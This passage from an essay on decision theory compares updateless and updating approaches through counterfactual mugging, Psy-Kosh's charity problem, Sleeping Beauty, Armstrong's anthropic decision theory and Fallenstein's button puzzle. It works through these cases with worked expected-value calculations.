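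This defence works only if the decisions of l-zombies make no difference to the real world, and in the blue-sky case they do. If the coin had landed heads, the sky would be green, and the people who now live under a blue sky would never have existed. But Omega would still have predicted what they would do and used its prediction to decide what happened to the people who did exist. If the l-zombies concluded that they were real and refused to pay, those people would lose the reward. We can't adopt a rule that only real people follow, because an l-zombie would apply it with the same confidence. Fallenstein therefore concludes that you should pay.

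Fallenstein's second reason is that the obvious ways of formalising the 2010 view go wrong when a choice affects whether the chooser exists.

But Fallenstein still denies that a late filter is good news. Suppose the plan that was best before the toss now requires you to choose what will destroy your own world. Fallenstein advises carrying out the plan and being deeply sad about it. The plan made humanity's survival very likely, but you could feel cheerful about that only in the world where humanity is about to die. In the world where humanity survives, the version of you who makes this choice is an l-zombie and feels nothing.

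Fallenstein therefore treats belief and action separately. A person should act updatelessly, but when she wants to know what the physical world is probably like, she may reason from her own existence.

### Does the argument need them?

The case for paying doesn't seem to depend on l-zombies. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, paying is the better plan because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent's program would do after heads. The model doesn't represent whether anyone is conscious, or whether an unrealised person exists as a mathematical object.

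In 2010, a reader made a similar point against Fallenstein's AI example. To predict the AI's action correctly, Omega has to account for everything the AI will believe, including that a living human built it. The AI will be just as sure of this in the predicted situation as in the real one, so its confidence can't help it tell which one it is in. This is true whether Omega simulates a whole mind or relies on statistics about similar machines.

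The l-zombies help answer someone who says, "I exist, so I know how the coin landed, so I may act on it." They show that a policy of reasoning this way would have led to a worse outcome if the coin had landed the other way. But they don't give that person a reason to care about that outcome. In the rescue, Boris knows that the coin landed heads, so the hundred people he would help by staying at home were never in danger. His unrealised counterpart has no experiences and gains nothing. If Boris gives the other world no weight, he can accept everything Fallenstein says about l-zombies and still go out.

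Soares's *notes on can you control the past* offers another way to make the choice seem less strange. Soares argues that if your algorithm runs in several places in the universe, there is no further fact about which instance is really you. So when a predictor runs a copy of the agent, the agent has little reason to identify only with the one who seems to be paying. This argument helps less with l-zombies, which by definition nobody runs. To include them, Fallenstein has to assume that every program someone could write exists at least as a mathematical object. Readers who reject that assumption can still accept Dai's comparison of plans, but they can't use l-zombies to defend it.

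### Rational choices or kept commitments?

A recent proposal is meant to avoid these questions by dividing the subject in two. Decision theory would cover which choice is rational now, and "commitment theory" would cover which choices an agent should bind her future self to make, even if those choices will be irrational when she makes them. Under this proposal, she should make a single "great commitment", as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

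Its examples include a traveller dying in the desert. Omega will drive her to a city only if it predicts that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, nobody can make her pay, and paying gains her nothing. She pays because she has made the great commitment, which is also why Omega picked her up. She is being loyal to her past self, like someone who gets up early because she told herself to the night before. Nobody has to believe that she changes the past or acts on behalf of people in other worlds.

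This is an attractive account of Ada, who had a plan to be loyal to. Whether it also works for Boris depends on what "good to have committed to" means. Under the proposal, the great commitment is good by definition, which is plausible for benefits still to come when the agent commits. But suppose she commits today, already knowing that the sky is blue and what Omega's rules are. A promise to pay under a blue sky would then cost her $100 with no prospect of a reward. To cover this case, the commitment has to include whatever she would have wanted before she knew anything about the sky. The proposal is meant to work this way, since the agent is supposed to work out afresh in each situation what the right earlier commitment would have been. But if nobody ever made or wanted that commitment, paying can't be an act of loyalty to an earlier self.

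In practice the gap may be small. The paper that proposes this approach points out that hardly anyone has been closely studied by a predictor before making such a commitment. It also argues that the approach ultimately fails, because a full justification for these choices can't avoid metaphysical questions about other possible worlds.

Some researchers also dislike this kind of indirect justification because you can't predict what such an agent will do without working out what her original theory would have told her to become, and then how that kind of agent would act. They prefer a theory whose reasons support the choice directly.

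### Four reasons to act updatelessly

Stastny considers what could motivate someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as it recommends. This needs explaining because an updateless choice is, roughly, one that looks bad from the agent's current perspective. Stastny finds four possible motives, which don't all apply to the same people. The table applies them to Boris and to a version of counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

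| Motive | Does it apply to Boris, who had no earlier chance to choose? | Does it apply if he already knew the mathematical fact? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier commitment | No | No, but it can cover facts he learns after committing |
| Concern for what happens in the other world | Yes, if he thinks that world is real enough or cares about it anyway | Only if he cares about impossible worlds |
| Suspicion that he is a simulation | Yes | Unclear |
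| Rejection of all updateful theories | Yes | It depends on the prior he adopts |

Concern for the other world can give Boris a reason to forgo the rescue, which the l-zombies couldn't. If he cares about the hundred people there in proportion to the prior probability of tails, forgoing the rescue is better by 45 expected lives, as it was for Ada. Some people will find this concern natural if they believe that both results of the toss happen somewhere. It is harder to share if the coin could only have landed one way. Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about logically impossible worlds, such as one where the trillionth digit of pi is odd when it is actually even. Orthodox causal decision theorists can't appeal to this concern, because nothing Boris does has a causal effect in the other world.

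The third motive is that Boris might be a simulation, so he doesn't need to care about an unreal world. Suppose that after tails the predictor makes its forecast by running a conscious simulation of him, in which he hears that the coin landed heads. If Boris thinks he is equally likely to be the real official or the simulation, his figures for staying at home and going out are the same as Ada's in the evening, and even a causal decision theorist would stay.

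This argument has several difficulties. The predictor is no longer entirely honest, because it tells the simulation that the coin landed heads when it landed tails. A simulation that uses little compute might behave differently from the real agent. The predictor could also simulate someone who reasons the same way but has different goals. If an agent who wants paperclips suspects that she is a simulation, she has no reason to help a real agent who wants staples. Fallenstein also rules out any motive based on possibly being a simulation, by stipulating that Omega can make its prediction without simulating anyone.

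Finally, someone may turn to UDT because every alternative seems to fail somewhere. Causal decision theory, for instance, does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills the boxes, and evidential decision theory has its own awkward cases. But a counterfactual mugging about a known mathematical fact doesn't clearly count against theories on which you should refuse to pay, because the world with the reward is impossible and one can equally say that you win by refusing.

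Stastny thinks most of the case for UDT comes from the trouble updateful theories have with anthropic reasoning. An agent who combines certain decision theories with certain rules for reasoning about which observer she is will accept bets from a bookmaker that guarantee her a loss. One reader replied that this is not a reason to reject anthropic reasoning, because nobody can avoid it. Anyone who uses her own existence as evidence has to decide how likely she was to exist in each world she considers possible.

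## What follows when the number or existence of deciders is uncertain?

When Boris had to decide whether to forgo a rescue, the best plan differed from the best updated choice because a predictor acted on a forecast. The two can also differ without a predictor, if chance determines how many people have to choose. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game of this kind, named after a user of the forum.

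Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. They sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a decider, and if it lands tails, nine of them do. The organiser tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says yes or no.

| Answers | Donation after heads (one decider) | Donation after tails (nine deciders) |
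|---|---|---|
| All say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say no | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten agree in advance that deciders will say "yes", the charity can expect ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. If they agree on "no", it gets $700 for certain, so "no" is the better plan.

Suppose Ada is one of the ten and learns that she is a decider. Her chance of becoming one was 10 per cent after heads and 90 per cent after tails, so she now thinks tails is 90 per cent likely. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, answering yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can make this calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average.

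The problem is called non-anthropic because nobody loses her memory or is copied. Being picked is ordinary evidence, and Ada is right to be 90 per cent confident of tails. One reader explained how correct beliefs can still lead the group to choose badly. Once people know whether they are deciders, the deciders will guess tails and the others will guess heads, so nine of the ten always guess correctly. The one person misled by the evidence is the only one without a say after tails, but she is the only decider after heads, so she is in charge half the time.

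### What the decider leaves out

The $550 and the $700 each combine cases in which Ada is a decider with cases in which she isn't.

| Plan for all deciders | Contribution from cases where Ada decides | Contribution from cases where she doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455 | 0.05 × $1,000 + 0.45 × $100 = $95 | $550 |
| Say no | 0.5 × $700 = $350 | 0.5 × $700 = $350 | $700 |

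When Ada updates, she keeps only the cases where she decides and doubles the figures, because she had an even chance of being a decider. In those cases, saying yes is better by $105 before the doubling. But if the others reason as she does, they will also say yes when she isn't asked, and in those cases saying yes is worse by $255. The sum doesn't split into separate parts for each thing Ada might learn, for much the same reason as in counterfactual mugging, except that the similarity between the deciders replaces the predictor.

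Someone outside the group could safely use the same evidence. Another reader imagined that each decider has a rock, and that an outsider who will make the decision alone opens one door at random. She should say yes if she finds a rock, since yes is then worth $910, and no otherwise. This rule raises $805 on average. But if a host always took her to a room with a rock, she would learn nothing about the coin from finding one, and yes would be worth $550 again. The group is in a similar position, because whoever answers is always a decider.

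These figures don't depend on whether the ten could meet beforehand. Suppose the organiser explains the game only after picking the deciders, so that they are in Boris's position and never had a chance to agree. Groups that say no will still raise $700, and groups that say yes will still average $550. If the reason for saying no is that it is the better plan by the coin's original odds, that reason applies equally to people who never met.

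### A million deciders

Fallenstein's version raises the stakes and reverses the numbers. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T, and if it lands tails, Omega asks just one person, picked at random. Humanity gets a good future if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the person asked chooses T. Otherwise Omega destroys the world.

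If everyone would choose H, the plan succeeds with probability 1/1000. If everyone would choose T, it succeeds with probability 999/1000. If only n of the million would choose T, the chance of success is 999/1000 × n/1,000,000, which is highest when n is one million. Fallenstein's simple updateless theory, SUDT, therefore recommends T.

But someone whom Omega asks has very strong evidence of heads. She was certain to be asked after heads and had a one-in-a-million chance after tails. The odds of heads to tails are now

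1/1000 × 1 : 999/1000 × 1/1,000,000,

or about 1,000 to 1. If she expects everyone to choose as she does, H seems almost certain to save the world. It is the best choice by her updated probabilities and the worst plan by the original ones.

Fallenstein calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging", because the person who chooses T does so mainly for the sake of worlds that her evidence has made very unlikely. It requires less of her than the original mugging, because a real person always has to answer after tails, and that person's reasoning determines what happens. Nobody has to suppose that l-zombies, the minds that never exist, make decisions.

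### Does each decider bear only a share of the responsibility?

Some readers of the charity problem thought that Ada could update and still say no. On their view, she should be 90 per cent confident that she is one of nine deciders, but she should also recognise that she would then bear only a ninth of the responsibility for the result. With this discount, her options are worth

yes: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

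no: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

The ranking now agrees with the plan, as it always will in problems of this form. If n of N people decide in some world, updating multiplies that world's weight by n/N and the discount divides it by n. Each world's weight is then its prior probability times 1/N, and because this factor is the same for every world, it doesn't affect the ranking. In Fallenstein's version, the discount divides the value of H after heads by a million, which makes T the better choice.

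It is less clear why Ada should accept the discount. The discounted figures, $110 and $140, aren't amounts the charity would receive. A reader proposed changing the rules so that the deciders split the donation equally and each passes on her share. The figures would then measure the money Ada passes on, but she wants the charity to have the money and doesn't care who hands it over. A ninth also doesn't measure the effect of her answer, because if eight other deciders say yes, her answer determines whether the charity gets $1,000 or nothing. The discount gives the right result because it cancels the update, and the best reason to use it seems to be that it leads back to the best plan.

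No discount is needed in one variant. Suppose the organiser questions every decider but counts only one answer, drawn at random, and tells Ada that hers will count. The probability that she would be a decider and have her answer drawn was 1/10 × 1 = 1/10 after heads and 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 after tails, so she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, values yes at $550, and says no. The conflict arises only when several people can receive the same news and act on it together.

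### Sleeping Beauty

As one reader pointed out, the charity problem would be mathematically the same if the coin determined how many copies of one person existed. The best-known problem of this kind is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they use a drug to make her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

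Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Sleeping Beauty should give each world its ordinary probability, then treat herself as a random member of some class of observers in that world, here her own awakenings. Heads therefore gets 1/2, and Monday and Tuesday after tails get 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who might exist. Her three possible awakenings are then equally likely, so heads gets 1/3.

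Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking seems to give her no new evidence about the coin, which favors SSA's answer of 1/2. But if she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3 under SSA, although the coin was fair and any second awakening is still to come. Under SIA, her credence at that point is 1/2, but only because she lowered it to 1/3 on waking.

In 1,000 runs, the coin will land heads about 500 times. That is half of the runs but only a third of the roughly 1,500 awakenings, so repeating the experiment doesn't settle whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3. The answer depends on whether we should count runs or awakenings.

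### Choosing a price without choosing a probability

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) proposes that Beauty can work out what to do without an answer. She needs to know the ordinary probabilities of the coin, her own preferences, and that she will decide the same way each time she wakes. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay?

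Let the price be x. After heads she buys one coupon and loses x. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. If she adds up the results of all her awakenings, a rule of buying is worth

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she instead treats each awakening as a separate person and cares about their average gain, the rule is worth

½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x,

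and she should pay no more than half a pound. The summing Beauty bets like someone who follows SIA and the averaging Beauty like someone who follows SSA, although both used a probability of 1/2 for the coin.

Armstrong derives these results from the plan that Beauty would want on Sunday, together with a principle of consistency. An agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her later self has different preferences or doesn't remember the commitment. This argument covers the standard case, but not the "incubator" version, in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms. None of these people had an earlier chance to choose.

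For the incubator, Armstrong adds a principle called irrelevant outside details. If identical agents face identical choices, with identical consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike however the problem came about. This is very close to the outcome-only view. To support the principle, Armstrong imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday except her preferences and her knowledge of the experiment, and that someone offers to restore her memories for a fee while she decides about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay. If remembering Sunday wouldn't help her decide, it is hard to see why having existed on Sunday should change the right price for the coupon.

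The argument works better against the view that an earlier choice matters than against updating. The "identical probabilities" in the principle are those of someone outside the experiment. A person who treats her own existence as evidence can accept that the incubator and the standard case should get the same answer, and still think that answer should start from a probability of 2/3 for tails.

The price also depends on whom Beauty cares about. Suppose she averages over everyone in the world, including k people who have no part in the experiment. The highest price she should pay becomes

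x = 2(1 + k) / (4 + 3k).

With no bystanders this is 1/2, with one it is about 0.57, and with very many it approaches 2/3. So an averaging agent's bets depend on people whom the bets don't affect. SSA has a similar difficulty, because its probabilities depend on which observers belong to the reference class.

Assuming that Beauty is selfish doesn't determine the price either. Suppose that after heads the incubator creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical person called Snow White, and that after tails it creates both. If Beauty gives no weight to a world where only Snow White exists, buying the coupon at price x has an expected value to her of ¼ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x), so she pays up to 2/3. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, the expected value is ½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x), so she pays up to 1/2. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept in cases like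 this.

### What this means for counting lives

An official who wants as many people as possible to survive has to add up the lives saved, so she resembles the summing Beauty. In the flood alarm example, the alarm rings at one station in a northern flood (probability 0.6) and at three in a southern one (0.4). Suppose each official who hears it has one boat to send north or south. Each boat sent to a southern flood saves ten people whom no other boat would reach, and a boat sent to a northern flood saves N people.

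If all the officials follow the same rule, sending the boats south saves an expected 0.4 × 30 = 12 people and sending them north saves 0.6 × N, so south is the better plan if N is below 20. An official's decision depends on her probability for a southern flood and on how many boats she thinks she is choosing for.

| Her probability of a southern flood | If she counts only her own boat, she goes south when N is below | If she counts every boat, she goes south when N is below |
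|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (SSA) | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | 20 | 60 |

She can reach the best plan either by using SIA and counting only her own boat, or by using SSA and counting all three. Armstrong observes that evidential decision theorists who accept SSA generally make the same choices as causal decision theorists who accept SIA, so one can't tell from an agent's behaviour which probabilities she holds.

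If she uses SIA and also counts all the boats, she counts the number of southern officials twice. With N at 30, she sends her boat south, although the plan of going north would save an expected 18 people instead of 12. *EDT with updating double counts* is about this mistake. A comment under that post describes how learning programs could learn the mistake by trial and error. When a bet wins, many copies are rewarded for having taken it, but when it loses, only a few are penalized. So the programs learn to bet even though they lose money on average.

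The number of people saved matters, not the number of officials. If all three southern boats would reach the same ten people, going south would save an expected four, and the threshold would drop to 6.7. For the same reason, the ordinary odds of the coin are right for the charity plan, in which nine deciders produce only one donation. An official who averaged over stations would use the lower threshold even when the boats save different people. She would then count thirty southern survivors as ten, which nobody who cares about the number of lives can accept.

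### Universes and other deciders

Armstrong also applies the theory to a famous objection to SIA, Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because his own existence makes the larger universe almost certain.

Suppose there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion of them in the large one. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher should bet on the large universe only at even odds, since he won't benefit from what the others win. A philosopher who cares equally about everyone should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if he is right, all the others win too. He can therefore have a reason to bet without being sure of the physics. The bet is still extreme, but no more so than other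 bets on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

According to the doomsday argument, SSA implies that humanity will probably die out soon, because we are more likely to be among the first hundred billion people if there won't be many more. Armstrong reproduces the effect with two coupons. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and its final population will be ten times as large if it does. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. If the smaller population counts as one unit, an agent who cares about average gain values the survival coupon at ½ × 1/10 = 0.05 and the other at ½ × (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 0.275. Both coupons are equally likely to pay, but she prefers the unrelated one, as if she expected doom, only because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people.

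These cases are simple because the deciders are identical. The ten people in the charity problem are not, and several readers objected that Ada can't assume the others will answer as she does. Armstrong answers this with "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents might reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility with the ordinary probabilities.

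Deciders who want the same thing and know the same facts can easily accept the linking that they will all give the same answer, and they then answer no. If their aims differ, they may prefer different linkings and have to negotiate. Armstrong sets this problem aside and therefore doesn't claim that rationality requires the extended theory.

### Can an agent update and still follow the best plan?

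An agent who follows causal decision theory treats the other deciders' answers as given and considers only the effect of her own. If Ada expects the others to say no, saying yes is worth $10 to her, since it raises money only if she is the sole decider, and saying no is worth $700. If she expects them to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no is worth only 0.1 × $700 = $70. She therefore gives whichever answer she expects from the others. She can update and still follow the best plan, but her reasoning supports the worse plan equally well.

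Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this happens quite generally, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They call a policy compatible with CDT if an agent who expects to follow it sees no action that would cause a better result. They start from a generalised version of SIA, in which an agent's credence that she is at a certain decision point is the expected number of times someone stands there, divided by the total expected number across all decision points.

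Suppose everyone whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy π is an exact copy of her. Let V(π) be the value of the policy by the prior probabilities. Then π is compatible with CDT exactly when

∂V(π)/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a,

which means that no small shift of probability towards any action would improve the policy as judged beforehand. The best plan always passes, because no shift of any size improves it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved this part in 1997. The result holds because a small change of policy makes a small difference at each decision point, and its total effect adds up these differences, weighted by how often someone reaches each point. SIA gives the points the same weights.

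A worse policy can pass too, because the test covers only small shifts. In the charity game, always saying yes passes even though the expected donation would be higher if every decider said no. If every decider said yes with probability 0.99 instead of 1, the expected donation would fall from $550 to about $510, because they might disagree.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and other agents who aren't copies. Newcomb's problem is the same two-box game, but with the box that may hold $1 million closed. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation of her gains an expected ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 by leaving the $1,000, even on causal grounds. If the predictor doesn't run simulations, she can still treat its forecast as something she might be, with a credence that depends on how strongly the forecast responds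 to changes in her policy. As long as the forecast is a differentiable function of her policy, the compatible policies are again those that no small shift would improve, and the best plan is among them.

In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea can cooperate with her twin Theodora or defect. Theodora has to make the same choice twice, with her memory erased in between. Dorothea gets 2 for defecting, and another 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

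F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

This is how Theodora would behave if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and copied the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

Three policies are compatible with CDT. Dorothea can cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and worth about 2.19. She can always defect, which is worth about 2.08. She can also cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst of all policies and worth about 1.68. CDT permits this last policy because an agent who expects to follow it sees neither action as better than the other.

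The results assume that the dependence is smooth and that the agents randomise independently of each other and from one occasion to the next. Smoothness rules out, for instance, a predictor who rewards an agent for being certain to cooperate but not for being 99.99 per cent likely to. If the dependence has jumps, the impossibility result for "faithful" theories of self-location applies, so CDT can miss the best plan. A theory is faithful if an agent who follows it always gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself who might exist, and believes that if she is that copy, she controls its action. The impossibility result also assumes that she gives no credence to being at a point nobody reaches.

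An official who wants to keep updating therefore has some room to do so. But she may have to take seriously the possibility that she is a forecast in somebody's mind, and she still needs a way to choose among the compatible policies. The obvious way is to compare their values using the prior probabilities. If she does that, she has already found the best plan and doesn't need the updated probabilities to decide what to do.

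### When the choice affects whether the chooser exists

In a puzzle by Fallenstein, an agent's policy affects whether anyone is ever in her position. The original uses a gruesome threat, but losing a dollar works just as well.

Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a box with a button. If you press it, you lose a dollar, and nothing else happens. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without giving you the button. The prediction had no influence on humanity's fate.

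It seems obvious that you shouldn't press. Suppose humanity had an even chance of flourishing, Omega's predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000,000 while a dollar is worth 1.

| World | Prior probability | If your policy is to press | If your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | Button; 999,999 | No button; 1,000,000 |
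| Humanity flourishes, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | No button; 1,000,000 | Button; 1,000,000 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | No button; 0 | Button; 0 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | Button; −1 | No button; 0 |

SUDT includes all four worlds. Pressing is worth 499,999.5 and refusing is worth 500,000, so it recommends refusing.

Fallenstein compares this with two ways of updating. Let m(w, π) be 1 if someone in your situation exists in world w when you follow policy π, and 0 otherwise. Here, being in your situation means holding the button. The first rule, naive Bayesian decision theory (NBDT), tells you to choose the policy with the highest value of

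Σ_w P(w | π) · u(o(w, π)), where P(w | π) = P(w) · m(w, π) / Σ_v P(v) · m(v, π).

NBDT uses the same functions o and u as SUDT, but removes the worlds in which nobody holds the button and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If you press, the button is evidence that humanity has flourished, and the policy is worth 0.99 × 999,999 − 0.01 × 1 = 989,999. If you refuse, the button is evidence of extinction, and the policy is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. NBDT therefore recommends pressing, as if pressing could save humanity.

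The other rule, pseudo-Bayesian decision theory (PBDT), keeps the prior probabilities but gives no weight to worlds where nobody is in your situation. It tells you to choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · m(w, π) · u(o(w, π)).

This differs from the NBDT formula only in that it doesn't divide by the total probability of holding the button. In ordinary cases your policy doesn't affect that total, so both rules rank policies the same way. They do here too, because the total is 0.5 whichever policy you follow. Pressing is worth 494,999.5 and refusing 5,000, so PBDT also recommends pressing.

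One might defend PBDT as an account of what some people want. Someone who doesn't care what happens in worlds where nobody is in her exact situation should press the button, and SUDT with her utilities would also recommend it. Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences, since they would make a person indifferent even to someone who was exactly like her until a few seconds ago but never got the button.

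If PBDT is only meant to imitate updating, it has a further flaw. Adding the same number to every utility shouldn't change what an agent prefers, but it can change what PBDT recommends. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that she will press a button. If the world with her in it has a utility of 5, PBDT recommends pressing, because a world without her counts as 0. If 10 is subtracted from every utility, PBDT recommends refusing, because −5 is less than 0.

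Fallenstein also mentions a rule that removes a world only if nobody would be in your situation there under any policy. This rule removes no worlds in the button problem, so it agrees with SUDT there. Fallenstein rejects it as ad hoc, partly because which worlds remain could depend on which actions are listed as options. Knowing no better rule, Fallenstein concludes that trying to update is hopeless in general.

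The button problem doesn't support so broad a conclusion. NBDT gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of having flourished when it evaluates pressing and 1 per cent when it evaluates refusing. An agent can instead update once, on the fact that she holds the button, and then treat humanity's fate as fixed while she compares her options. Whatever probability she gives to extinction, pressing costs a dollar and changes nothing else, so she refuses. One reader asked whether the puzzle differs in principle from a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that objection, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and a person gives up smoking to avoid evidence that she has the gene. Someone who quits for that reason, like someone who presses the button, confuses getting good news with bringing about a good result.

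The theorem about smooth dependence supports the same conclusion. A policy of pressing with probability q is worth 500,000 − q/2 by the prior probabilities. Lowering q raises this value, so refusing is the only policy compatible with CDT under the modified version of SIA. This way of updating gives the right answer, though you have to allow that you might be Omega's forecast instead of the person with the button.

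The puzzle is a more serious problem for people who want to treat a prediction as depending on their choice and also discard the worlds that their evidence excludes. The comment under *EDT with updating double counts* also attributes the problem to this combination and says that evidential decision theory works well without updating, although *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends keeping both. A causal agent who updates in the ordinary way avoids the problem, but only because she ignores any connection between her choice and the prediction. Ignoring it does her no harm here because the prediction had no effect on whether humanity survived, whereas in the predictor's coin toss the prediction determined whether a hundred people survived.

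## Why do some hold that only present evidence should guide a choice?

After heads, Boris knows that the hundred people were never in danger and that ten others will die unless he goes out. Many people think he should go out. They hold that he has one decision to make, that he should use everything he knows to make it, and that he need not follow a plan that was best for someone who knew less.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes clear that neither side wants Boris to avoid learning things. The question is why a decision made beforehand, or one that someone could have made, should determine what he chooses now.

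DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written several defences of updating, starts from time-slice rationality, an idea from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Lenman quotes its two central claims in *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book. One is that every requirement of rationality concerns an agent at a single time. The other is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

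On this view, Ada in the evening and Ada in the morning are two decision-makers in the rescue case. They want the same thing but have different evidence, and neither is bound by the other's evidence. In the morning, she should treat her earlier self like a colleague she may need to coordinate with. If their decisions together lead to a loss that another pair of decisions would have avoided, that doesn't show that either decision was irrational, because neither self fully controlled what the other did.

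### Winning from which standpoint?

Supporters of updateless theories often say that rationality means winning. In the game with two transparent boxes, the predictor usually puts $1 million in the second box only for people who would then leave the $1,000 in the first. Before she sees the boxes, Ada would like to be such a person. Once she sees the million, taking both boxes makes her $1,000 richer than taking only the second. DiGiovanni sees no reason to measure her success from a standpoint she no longer occupies. One might reply that she is choosing a policy, and that the policy of taking one box makes the most money. DiGiovanni thinks this reply begs the question, because that policy makes the most money only by the probabilities of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes.

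DiGiovanni thinks Ada should bind herself beforehand if she can, in which case she needs no updateless theory. But on DiGiovanni's view, merely intending to leave the $1,000 doesn't bind her later self, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

This may seem to prove too much, since some time always passes between deciding and acting. DiGiovanni replies that usually the agent learns nothing relevant in between, or else her intention already determines what she will do, so she has nothing left to decide. People also get themselves to do things they won't feel like doing later, such as going to the gym. But someone who has made the effort to get there usually finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret usually wants to keep it because of her conscience. By contrast, DiGiovanni struggles to imagine seeing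 the open boxes and feeling worse about taking both.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues the opposite using the traveller in the desert, whom the driver rescues only if he foresees that she will pay in the city. She would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off her arm if she didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, who finds them both in the city, doesn't burn $5 when the frail and harmless driver demands it. The mother values her child's survival as much as the traveller does, but burning the money would do nothing for it. The comparison leaves out that the rescue depended on the driver's prediction of what the traveller would do, and not on her mother's willingness to burn money. DiGiovanni can still say that once they are in the city, neither woman can affect whether the rescue happened.

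This position fits the outcome-only view, because an earlier chance to choose can affect which options Ada still has but not which of them is better. DiGiovanni therefore rejects resolute choice. DiGiovanni also worries that people who think they have committed may have formed only an intention, which gives a predictor no reason to expect them to pay.

It is harder to accept that nothing has gone wrong when a series of choices leaves someone worse off. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* opens with a person who loses out by trading a banana for an apple and then trading back. This person seems irrational, but it isn't obvious what requirement they broke at any one moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes people whose large concerns stay the same but who serve them very badly through a series of decisions. DiGiovanni answers in part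 that the earlier self can look ahead and refuse the first trade. However, looking ahead doesn't help in some cases.

### A loss that foresight doesn't prevent

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses two bets with Sleeping Beauty, adapted from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Briggs. She can take one bet on Sunday, before the coin toss, and another each time she wakes. Here are the bets, with convenient sums filled in.

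| | Heads (one waking) | Tails (two wakings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Waking bet | −$19 | +$6 each time |
| Both bets | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth ½ × $17 − ½ × $14 = $1.50, so she takes it. Suppose she accepts SIA, and so gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. If she also follows evidential decision theory, she counts the winnings from both wakings after tails, because she knows she will decide the same way each time. The waking bet is then worth ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67, so she takes that too. Together, the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

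If Beauty foresees on Sunday that she will take the waking bet, she still does better by taking the Sunday bet too. The waking bet alone is worth −$3.50 on average by Sunday's probabilities, and the Sunday bet improves that by $1.50. She can avoid the loss only by binding herself to refuse the waking bet.

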